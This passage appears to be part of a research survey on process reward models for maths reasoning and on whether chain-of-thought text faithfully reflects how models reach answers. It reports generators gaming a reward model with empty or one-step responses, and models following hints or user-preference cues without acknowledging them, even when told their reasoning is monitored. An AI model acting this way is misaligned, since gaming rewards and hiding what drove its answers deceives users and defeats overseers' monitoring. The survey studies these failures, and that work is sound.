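The minimum rule would give this chain 0.39, even though the mistake has probably been fixed. The state after the last step scores 0.86, which reflects the correction.

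This structure lets the scorer learn from step labels and final outcomes together. Its loss is the sum of two cross-entropy terms. One compares g_t with the label of each labelled step, and the other compares the last g with whether the solution was correct. Because the last g depends on every earlier α and β, training on the outcome also adjusts the scorer's estimates for unlabelled steps. The researchers used 20% of PRM800K for the step labels and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.

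Nearly all the labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so they include almost no examples of a later step repairing an error. The scorer has to learn about repairs mainly from outcome labels. The researchers used outcome data that an LLM judge had filtered to reduce the number of right answers with unsound reasoning. If some of these remain, the scorer can still learn to treat an uncorrected mistake as repaired.

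## Whether classifier scores measure the quality of reasoning

Researchers test trained scorers in three ways. They compare the scores with experts' labels for individual steps, as in ProcessBench. In best-of-N selection, they have the scorer pick one of N solutions and count how often the chosen answer is right. They also train a generator to earn high scores and check whether it solves more problems.

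Step-label agreement, best-of-N selection and training test a scorer in different ways, so it can pass one test and fail another. To agree with step labels, it has to identify invalid steps even in solutions that reach the right answer. Best-of-N selection only requires it to rank a right answer above the wrong ones, which it might do from the last line alone. Training pushes the generator toward whatever scores highest, so the scorer's mistakes on a few unusual texts can matter more than its accuracy on ordinary ones.

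Suppose a model writes two solutions to the bike trip problem. The first misplaces the second stop but still reaches the correct answer, 25 miles. The second is sound until an error in the last line gives 35. Both chains are invalid, so a perfect measure of validity would score them equally, but best-of-N evaluation counts only the first as a correct choice.

### Three sources of labels, two rankings

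*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this problem while building scorers. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built GPRM. The team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using step labels from three sources: Monte Carlo estimates, a prompted model's verdicts, and the human labels in PRM800K. The Monte Carlo rule counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. Each PRM then chose one of eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets.

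| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The Monte Carlo PRM did worst on hard problems. It had the highest F1 of the three on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH it found the first error in 12.1% of the flawed solutions and accepted 54.4% of the sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 29.8% and accepted 86.3%, even though all its training problems came from MATH.

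The ranking on best-of-8 is less secure, because only one percentage point separates first from last. About two-thirds of the Monte Carlo version's lead over the human-labelled one comes from one set, Minerva Math, and the lead averages 0.4 points on the other six sets. The lead could also be an underestimate, because the researchers scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and they found that PRMs with Monte Carlo labels choose better when only the last step's score counts.

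None of the three matched a majority vote, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 scores also barely differed between PRMs that were 16 points apart on ProcessBench, so best-of-8 is a poor test of whether a PRM can detect a bad step.

### Right answers with faulty steps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N evaluation gives a scorer credit for choosing such a solution, and a scorer that gives it a low score may choose one with a wrong answer instead.

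"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" reports how often process reward models (PRMs) found the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step. Its averages give the seven solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every solution counts equally, a public PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found about 14% of the errors, and one trained on PRM800K found 33%. The two PRMs released with the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, found 56% and 66%.

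The clearest evidence that selection and error detection are separate skills comes from comparing the larger of these with an outcome verifier of the same size, also from the Qwen team.

| Scorer, 72 billion parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | 68.9% | 38.9% |
| PRM | 69.3% | 78.3% |

The outcome verifier was trained to score whole solutions, so to get step scores, the researchers had to run it on each solution up to each step. It was nearly as good as the process reward model (PRM) at choosing answers but about half as good at finding errors.

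Some PRMs appear to work much like outcome verifiers. Four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines it, so these PRMs were often scoring the answer. Solutions whose only mistake is in the last line probably don't fully explain this pattern, because the Qwen PRMs gave the final step the lowest score much less often on the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

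### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

To fix this, the team labeled each solution with both Monte Carlo estimates and a prompted model, and kept it for training only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on them matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on the prompted model's labels for the full set, and clearly beat one trained on Monte Carlo labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. The team used the same filter for the PRMs it released.

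They also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Requiring more successes made the PRM worse on both tests. Stricter rules approve fewer invalid steps but reject more valid ones, and rejecting valid steps apparently hurt the PRM more than approving invalid ones.

The filter tends to remove examples that could teach a PRM to reject faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. If a faulty step doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right answer, the Monte Carlo label will usually be positive. If the prompted model catches the fault, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution. This may partly explain why both released PRMs missed many of the flaws in VAIR, although they did better than the other PRMs on the 521 solutions in ProcessBench.

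### From one criterion to another

Lee and Hockenmaier used the same results to ask whether scorers that judge validity well also judge utility well. They treated ProcessBench as the test of validity and best-of-8 as the test of utility. Across the PRMs they compared, the R² between the two scores was 0.69, meaning that one score accounts for 69% of the variation in the other. Validity and coherence were more closely related.

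The R² of 0.69 may partly reflect general model quality, because the PRMs differ in size, base model and amount of training data, and a generally better model will do better on both tests. Among PRMs built on the same base model, those trained on utility labels were much worse at judging validity, so a developer can't assume that a good utility scorer also measures validity.

ROSCOE and RECEVAL use ready-made entailment classifiers, which may be weak at judging validity, meaning whether one step follows from another. In the survey's comparison of validity and groundedness, a classifier of this kind was good at checking steps in REVEAL against the supplied evidence but fell more than 10 points behind prompted language models at judging validity.

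### Step-label scores in 2026

The next table compares recent PRMs with prompted general models. RSP, from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, is the scorer that tracks broken and repaired states. uPRM is the PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without labels, and its ProcessBench figure is the average of its four published scores.

| Judge | Base model or size | Training data | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
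|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM-14B | 14 billion parameters | Solutions with inserted errors, then hard cases from PRM800K | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| GPRM-4B | 4 billion parameters | The same | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | 7 billion parameters | Not compared here | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Filtered Monte Carlo labels | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | A fifth of PRM800K, plus outcome labels | – | 65.8 |
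| uPRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | PRM800K solutions without their labels | – | 48.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | – | – | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | – | – | 70.3 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | – | 66.8 | 61.9 |

In the GPRM paper, Zhang and colleagues report leads of 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench over strong baselines. Those figures compare the 14-billion-parameter GPRM with R-PRM, an older 7-billion-parameter PRM. The leads over GenPRM-7B, which is in the same tables, are 7.2 and 1.5 points, and the smaller GPRM only ties with GenPRM-7B on ProcessBench.

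GPRM's advantage on PRMBench is also largest in the category least related to validity. GPRM-4B leads GenPRM-7B by almost 10 points at spotting redundant and circular steps, compared with 4.4 points on soundness and 2.3 on sensitivity to missing or misleading conditions. Its training may help too, because it was trained on solutions with deliberately inserted errors, which is also how PRMBench was made, while ProcessBench has only natural errors. The PRM800K cases used in the last training stage could overlap with PRMBench, whose solutions come from the same collection, but that stage added just one point, so any overlap explains at most a small part of the advantage.

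All the prompted models in these tables date from 2024, so beating GPT-4o is weak evidence that a trained PRM can compete with a current general model. Even o1-mini leads every PRM on ProcessBench by at least 9 points (the largest Qwen PRM, at 78.3%, comes closest). The best prompted models also did far better than trained step scorers on Hard2Verify and VAIR, which are harder and newer tests. Trained PRMs still make sense for scoring millions of steps, because conventional ones need little compute.

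### Images, agents and other subjects

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several tests with step labels. Of those it describes, only BIG-Bench Mistake and MR-Ben go beyond mathematics. MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and coding.

GPRM offers some evidence of transfer. Its developers had it find the earliest error in records of AI agents doing simulated household chores, shopping online and answering research questions, without training it on such tasks. GPRM-14B identified the correct step in 54% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and 45% for GPT-4.1 inside a system designed for debugging agents. GPRM did best on the research questions (67%) and worst on the chores (46%), where a step is an action in an environment and least resembles a step in a proof.

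*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 prompted models, including GPT-5.2, on similar records. One of its two measures pools all the steps, so long records count for more. The other is the share of records in which the judge correctly identifies the first error, or in which neither the judge nor the annotators find one. A judge that never reports an error would therefore get a score on this second measure equal to the share of error-free records.

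Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems with images and checked its calibration, or how well its scores matched actual success rates. They subtracted the observed success rate from each predicted score. The errors were spread around zero on new problems of a familiar kind, but were much larger on geometry problems from a source the PRM hadn't seen. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, and more so for unfamiliar problems.

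How much inflated scores matter depends on how they are used. If every candidate solution to a problem gets a score that is 0.2 too high, best-of-N still picks the same one. But someone who accepts any solution above 0.8 will accept many more bad ones, especially from a weak model on unfamiliar problems, where more of the solutions are bad.

BetaPRM is a PRM that also predicts how reliable its scores are. Li and colleagues had PRMs with four base models choose among 16 solutions to image problems. BetaPRM's choices were 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average than an ordinary PRM's, but it was about as good at finding faulty steps. The comparison changed both the PRM and the selection rule, because BetaPRM used a rule that penalizes uncertain steps.

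### Checking against a reference answer

Some trained verifiers receive the correct answer and only check whether a response matches it. Comparing the text isn't enough, because the same answer can take many forms. A verifier has to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same substance, and y = 2x + 1 and x = (y − 1)/2 as the same line.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. The table compares math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, with a prompted open model.

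| Answer format | math-verify | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6% | 97.6% |
| Algebraic expression | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 99.0% |
| Free text | 8.6% | 92.6% |

Rejecting everything would have scored 50%, so math-verify must often have returned no usable verdict on the last two formats. A program like this can support training on problems with numerical answers but be useless for almost anything else.

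The researchers also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.6%. Since 709 of the responses were wrong, a verifier that rejected all of them would have scored 70.9%. The selection method makes low scores likely, but the result still means that these models were almost no help on the cases where people would most want a second opinion.

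Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the main set fell from 90% to 74% without the reference answer. PRMs normally work without a reference answer, so their task is closer to this harder version.

A separate test, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Experts judged an open model's response to each. The best specialized verifier, given only the final answer, was right 96.5% of the time in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Its overall accuracy of 89.1% implies roughly 79% in mathematics, if the four subjects count equally. Specialized verifiers tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms, while general models accepted more of those but also more wrong answers. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the verifier saw only the answer or the whole response,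 which averaged about 4,500 tokens. High scores on this test are evidence of good answer matching, but only weak evidence that a verifier can judge reasoning.

### Training a generator against a scorer

Ordinary tests use chains that were written without the scorer in mind, whereas reinforcement learning adapts the generator to the scorer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains why scores that are too high are especially harmful here. In a standard form of this training, the best possible generator follows

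new probability of a step ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the step's score and β controls how closely training holds the generator to its original behavior. Suppose a model chooses between a valid step, with a probability of 90%, and a flawed one, with a probability of 10%. If the PRM gives the valid step 0.6 and the flawed step 0.9, and β is 0.1, the flawed step's probability rises to 69%. When there are several valid steps to choose from, a score that is too low for one of them does less harm, because the others remain. A flawed step with an inflated score takes probability from all of them.

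The simplest way to detect this is to track both the score and the accuracy during training, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does for two public PRMs. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for weaknesses more directly, by taking altered chains whose correctness has verifiably changed and measuring whether the PRM scores the altered version higher than the original.

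Gadetsky and colleagues trained generators against two PRMs, uPRM and one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Both PRMs had the same base model and training solutions. The reward for a solution was approximately its lowest step score.

Every generator trained against the human-labelled PRM eventually collapsed into writing nothing or almost nothing, and the PRM gave these empty responses a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 of the planned 532 training rounds, and a smaller model collapsed after several hundred. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the data didn't reliably prevent the collapse, and in one case the collapse came sooner.

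With uPRM, both mathematics models finished training normally. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, had a milder failure after about 100 rounds, in which it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked to find c in the parabola y = x² + bx + c from two points on the curve, it wrote that one starts by using the two points. uPRM scored this 0.98. The six published examples of this kind scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and none contains an answer.

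Giving 0.65 to a blank response is an error by the PRM. The opening step about the parabola, however, is valid, and a PRM that measures validity should give it a high score. The flaw in that case was in the reward, which had no term for finishing the problem. A chain with one safe step is also less likely than a complete solution to contain a low-scoring step.

To learn why uPRM held up better, the researchers trained another PRM in the conventional way on uPRM's labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the generator learned to write its whole solution as a single long step. The researchers conclude that which weakness a generator learns to exploit depends more on the labels than on the training method.

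Training against a PRM can still improve results before it collapses. The smaller mathematics model averaged 43.2% on three sets of problems after training on correct answers alone. It averaged 45.8% with the human-labelled PRM at the last checkpoint before the collapse, and 47.3% with uPRM.

RSP limited the danger by using PRM scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed, and rewarding correct answers otherwise. With a PRM trained on PRM800K, the generator still fell slightly, from 59.2% to 59.0%, while training on answers alone reached 63.0%. RSP reached 65.4%. Its whole lead over answer-only training came from one of the six test sets, AIME, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%. On the other five, it was slightly behind on average.

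### When a poor measure makes good choices

Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM's accuracy does not fully predict its usefulness, and the results for their own PRM, uPRM, support this. uPRM scores about 25 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench, but when both chose among eight solutions by a Qwen mathematics model, uPRM reached 60.1% and the Qwen PRM 60.6%.

The argument makes sense if the only goal is to get the right answer. A solver should continue the partial solution most likely to succeed, and a valid but irrelevant step doesn't make success more likely. Mixing utility into the score therefore helps the solver, even though it makes the score a worse measure of validity.

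RSP provides the strongest evidence because it compares versions of the same scorer trained on different labels and tests each in four ways. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the scorer keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the process repeats.

| Labels used in training | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
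| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

The classifier trained on both outcome and step labels did best on every test. It beat the one trained on outcome labels alone by 9.6 points on ProcessBench, but by only 0.2 on best-of-N. In beam search, training on outcome labels alone beat training on step labels alone by nearly 10 points. Outcome labels may have helped partly because more of the training solutions had them than had step labels.

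The near tie between uPRM and its rivals on best-of-8 is weaker evidence that they are equally useful, because the test didn't separate any of the PRMs. All ten, good and bad, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and on one of the three problem sets uPRM's own results varied by more than two points between runs. Selection helped more when the generator was weak. With uPRM guiding a search over 256 solutions, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 14.6% to 31.7%, 6.9 points better than majority voting. For larger models the gains were smaller, and voting was hard to beat.

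The defence also applies only where the answer is what matters. A student who reads the chosen solution to learn the method, or a mathematician who needs a proof, gets little from a scorer that ranks a flawed chain above others because it reaches the correct answer.

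## Whether the written chain shows how the model reached its answer

Even a scorer that judged validity perfectly would assess only the text. A valid chain can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the model's answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern, so the answer is no. This reasoning is correct. But when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model usually answered no again, this time writing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.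 Comparing hemispheres gives a yes to the second question, so the comparison probably didn't decide the first answer, at least not every time.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the reverse case. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. An Anthropic model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its chain to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The altered chain is invalid because it contradicts the problem, but it is faithful at least in the sense that the answer depended on it.

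### Changing the chain

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains averaged four sentences, and the researchers altered them in four ways:

- Truncation: cut the chain after each sentence, ask for the answer immediately, and check whether it matches the answer from the full chain.
- Inserted mistakes: have another model rewrite one sentence so that it is wrong, let the tested model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes.
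- Paraphrase: have another model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, let the tested model continue, and compare accuracy.
- Filler: replace the whole chain with dots and compare accuracy.

Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy, so its exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information that helped the model. Replacing the chain with dots didn't help, so extra processing alone doesn't explain why chains help. The effects of cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns of the table give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers made each change.

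| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

A changed answer is good evidence that the model was using its chain, but not that the chain was helping, as the LogiQA results show. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have already known the answer, as it nearly always did on ARC Easy. Or it may have read the inserted mistake and repaired it, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did when Ikram and colleagues gave it flawed chains to continue. This test would count the repaired chains as ignored.

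On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. But a better model needs the chain less, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the finding came from a single family of models.

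### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without editing them. They sampled repeated continuations, as developers do for Monte Carlo labels, but counted how often small Qwen3 models reached the chain's original answer, right or wrong. With 50 continuations from every step, they estimated how much each step changed the chance of reaching that answer. In one chain, two steps begin almost identically, by suggesting that there may be an error. The first had no effect, while the second led the model to a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

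Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and judges reading the text were bad at finding them. Training a judge for the task helped mainly with chains that ended in wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were actually important in chains with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in chains with correct answers.

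A step with no measured effect can still be necessary. If a model always computes a subtotal correctly, writing it down doesn't change the chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. A high chance of success at the first step can also mislead. With thinking mode on, there were far more problems where the smallest model was likely to succeed from the first step. Du and colleagues infer that such problems are in effect solved before the response begins. But every continuation contains a full new chain, so the model may instead be working out the answer reliably each time.

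These results are a reason to be cautious about labels that infer a model's process from its text. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 chains for failures such as "post-hoc rationalization", or reasoning backward from an answer. On one mathematics set, when GPT-4o had detected a failure, models trained to reason at length got 40.8% of the answers right, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. The researchers call this recovery, but their list of failures includes lucky guesses, which are correct by definition.

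### Adding a hint to the prompt

Another test changes the prompt instead of the chain:

1. Ask a question normally and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge decide whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models, for example by arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains gave other reasons.

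Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

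Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with more explicit hints, and found 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The rates also depended heavily on the method of judging.

| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other judges |
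|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method accepted any chain that contained a relevant keyword, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint. A chain that mentions the professor but then reaches its answer without relying on the hint would meet only the keyword standard.

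A 2026 replication on 30 models, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, also failed to reproduce Anthropic's numbers for DeepSeek-R1. An automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the experiments. When Claude 3 Opus judged R1's chains, the acknowledgment rate was close to Anthropic's figure, but it was much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same chains. The replication also contradicts Anthropic's reports that hint tests no longer worked on some newer models because the models rarely used the hints. Every Claude model tested in the replication still followed some hints.

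All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of this gap arose because a model that fails a question once may solve it on a second attempt without needing the correct hint. Dropping questions that the models sometimes solved unaided reduced the median gap from 34 points to 19.

Reasoning chains are also less likely to show a hint's influence when the hint resembles information an AI agent comes across in its work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived in the user's message or through a tool. When the answer matched the user's preference, every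 model was less likely to record in its reasoning a decision to tailor the answer if the preference was only implied or came through a tool. Providing the evidence through a tool instead of the message lowered the rate by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

Some of those answers would probably have matched the preference anyway, because each question has two sides and only 43% to 58% of the answers in each condition followed the cue. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the cue.

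### Asking the question both ways

Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions like the one about the river, without hints and with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

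The reversed wording may also cause a model to recall different facts, in which case the chain could be an accurate record of bad recall. In the median model, about half the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which poor recall can't explain.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to Putnam competition problems. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one unsuccessful example for n = 2, then ruled out every n above 1, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that doesn't appear in the chain. A strict grader would reject this proof without needing to know how the model found the answer.

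### What an unmentioned hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of a network's computation. In tests on three small models, they replaced chains that had failed the hint test with dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so some chains had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

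They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that reach the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For Gemma-3-4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, the result was close to 90% with 16 chains. This is weaker support than it seems, because if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 1 − 0.87^16 = 89% of the time. A reader who sees one chain would still usually find no mention of the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or visual patterns, sampling more chains barely raised the result.

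### Tasks that need written steps

The hints in these tests are usually so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. Nwadike and colleagues explain that harder tasks are different because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a problem needs more sequential steps than this allows, the model needs intermediate results, which it can store by writing them down.

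METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written steps to use the clue, METR found only three chains that plausibly contained neither those steps nor a mention of the clue.

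METR's standard allowed a model to lie about where an idea came from, as long as its calculation was visible. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model passes even though it falsely writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful, even when the clues were complex. METR also needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them more open about using them.

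In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 replication of related work, Dhoot tested 11 models from six developers. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing it, but rarely followed hints that required computation. With simple hints, gpt-oss-120b followed the hint without disclosing it 3 percentage points more often than it chose the hinted answer when given no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points.

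A chain is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the task is hard for that model, so this evidence weakens as models improve. On addition problems, Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the chain as models grew larger and the sums became easier. Even steps that are necessary for the answer may be invalid or unclear to a reader.

### Grading the product or the process

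Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to assess chains for both faithfulness and validity. When faithfulness is imperfect, they favor measuring and improving it over ignoring the chains. But they consider validity more direct evidence of reasoning ability, since a model can faithfully record bad reasoning.

In practice, competition graders judge only the written proof, not how the student found it. A proof earns the same mark whether it came from insight or from trial and error, and it is still valid if its author guessed the result first. This is the right standard for someone who needs a correct proof, and none of the evidence from hints counts against it.

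Judging a chain only as a product is not enough when the grade is supposed to predict what the model will do next. Gemini's first chain about the Ajay River is excellent as a product, but anyone who took it as the model's method would wrongly predict the model's answer to the reversed question. Testing the model on altered problems can reveal this mismatch without access to its internal computation.

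Other readers want to know why a model made a decision. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against using chains for this, and found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems presented chains as a way to make models interpretable. A doctor who checks only that the argument is valid can't tell whether a recommendation came from the test results or from the patient's own guess.

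### When the evaluator sees only a summary

Many developers of closed models don't release the full chain. In the replication on 30 models, the GPT and Gemini models and the newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, provided only a summary. GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the wrong hints they followed, but the summarizer may have left out acknowledgments that were in the full chain. Their acknowledgment rates therefore can't be reliably compared with those of open-weight models.

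Open-weight models give some idea of how much of the full chain can be missing from the text that users see. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may just leave out most of the reasoning.

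A summary also makes validity harder to grade, because it can omit a step or hide a mistake that was in the chain. Outside evaluators who have only the summary can't run the tests by Lanham and colleagues, which require cutting or altering the chain itself. They can still grade a proof given as the model's final answer, because they have its full text. They can also still use reversed questions, since finding the inconsistent pairs requires only the model's answers.
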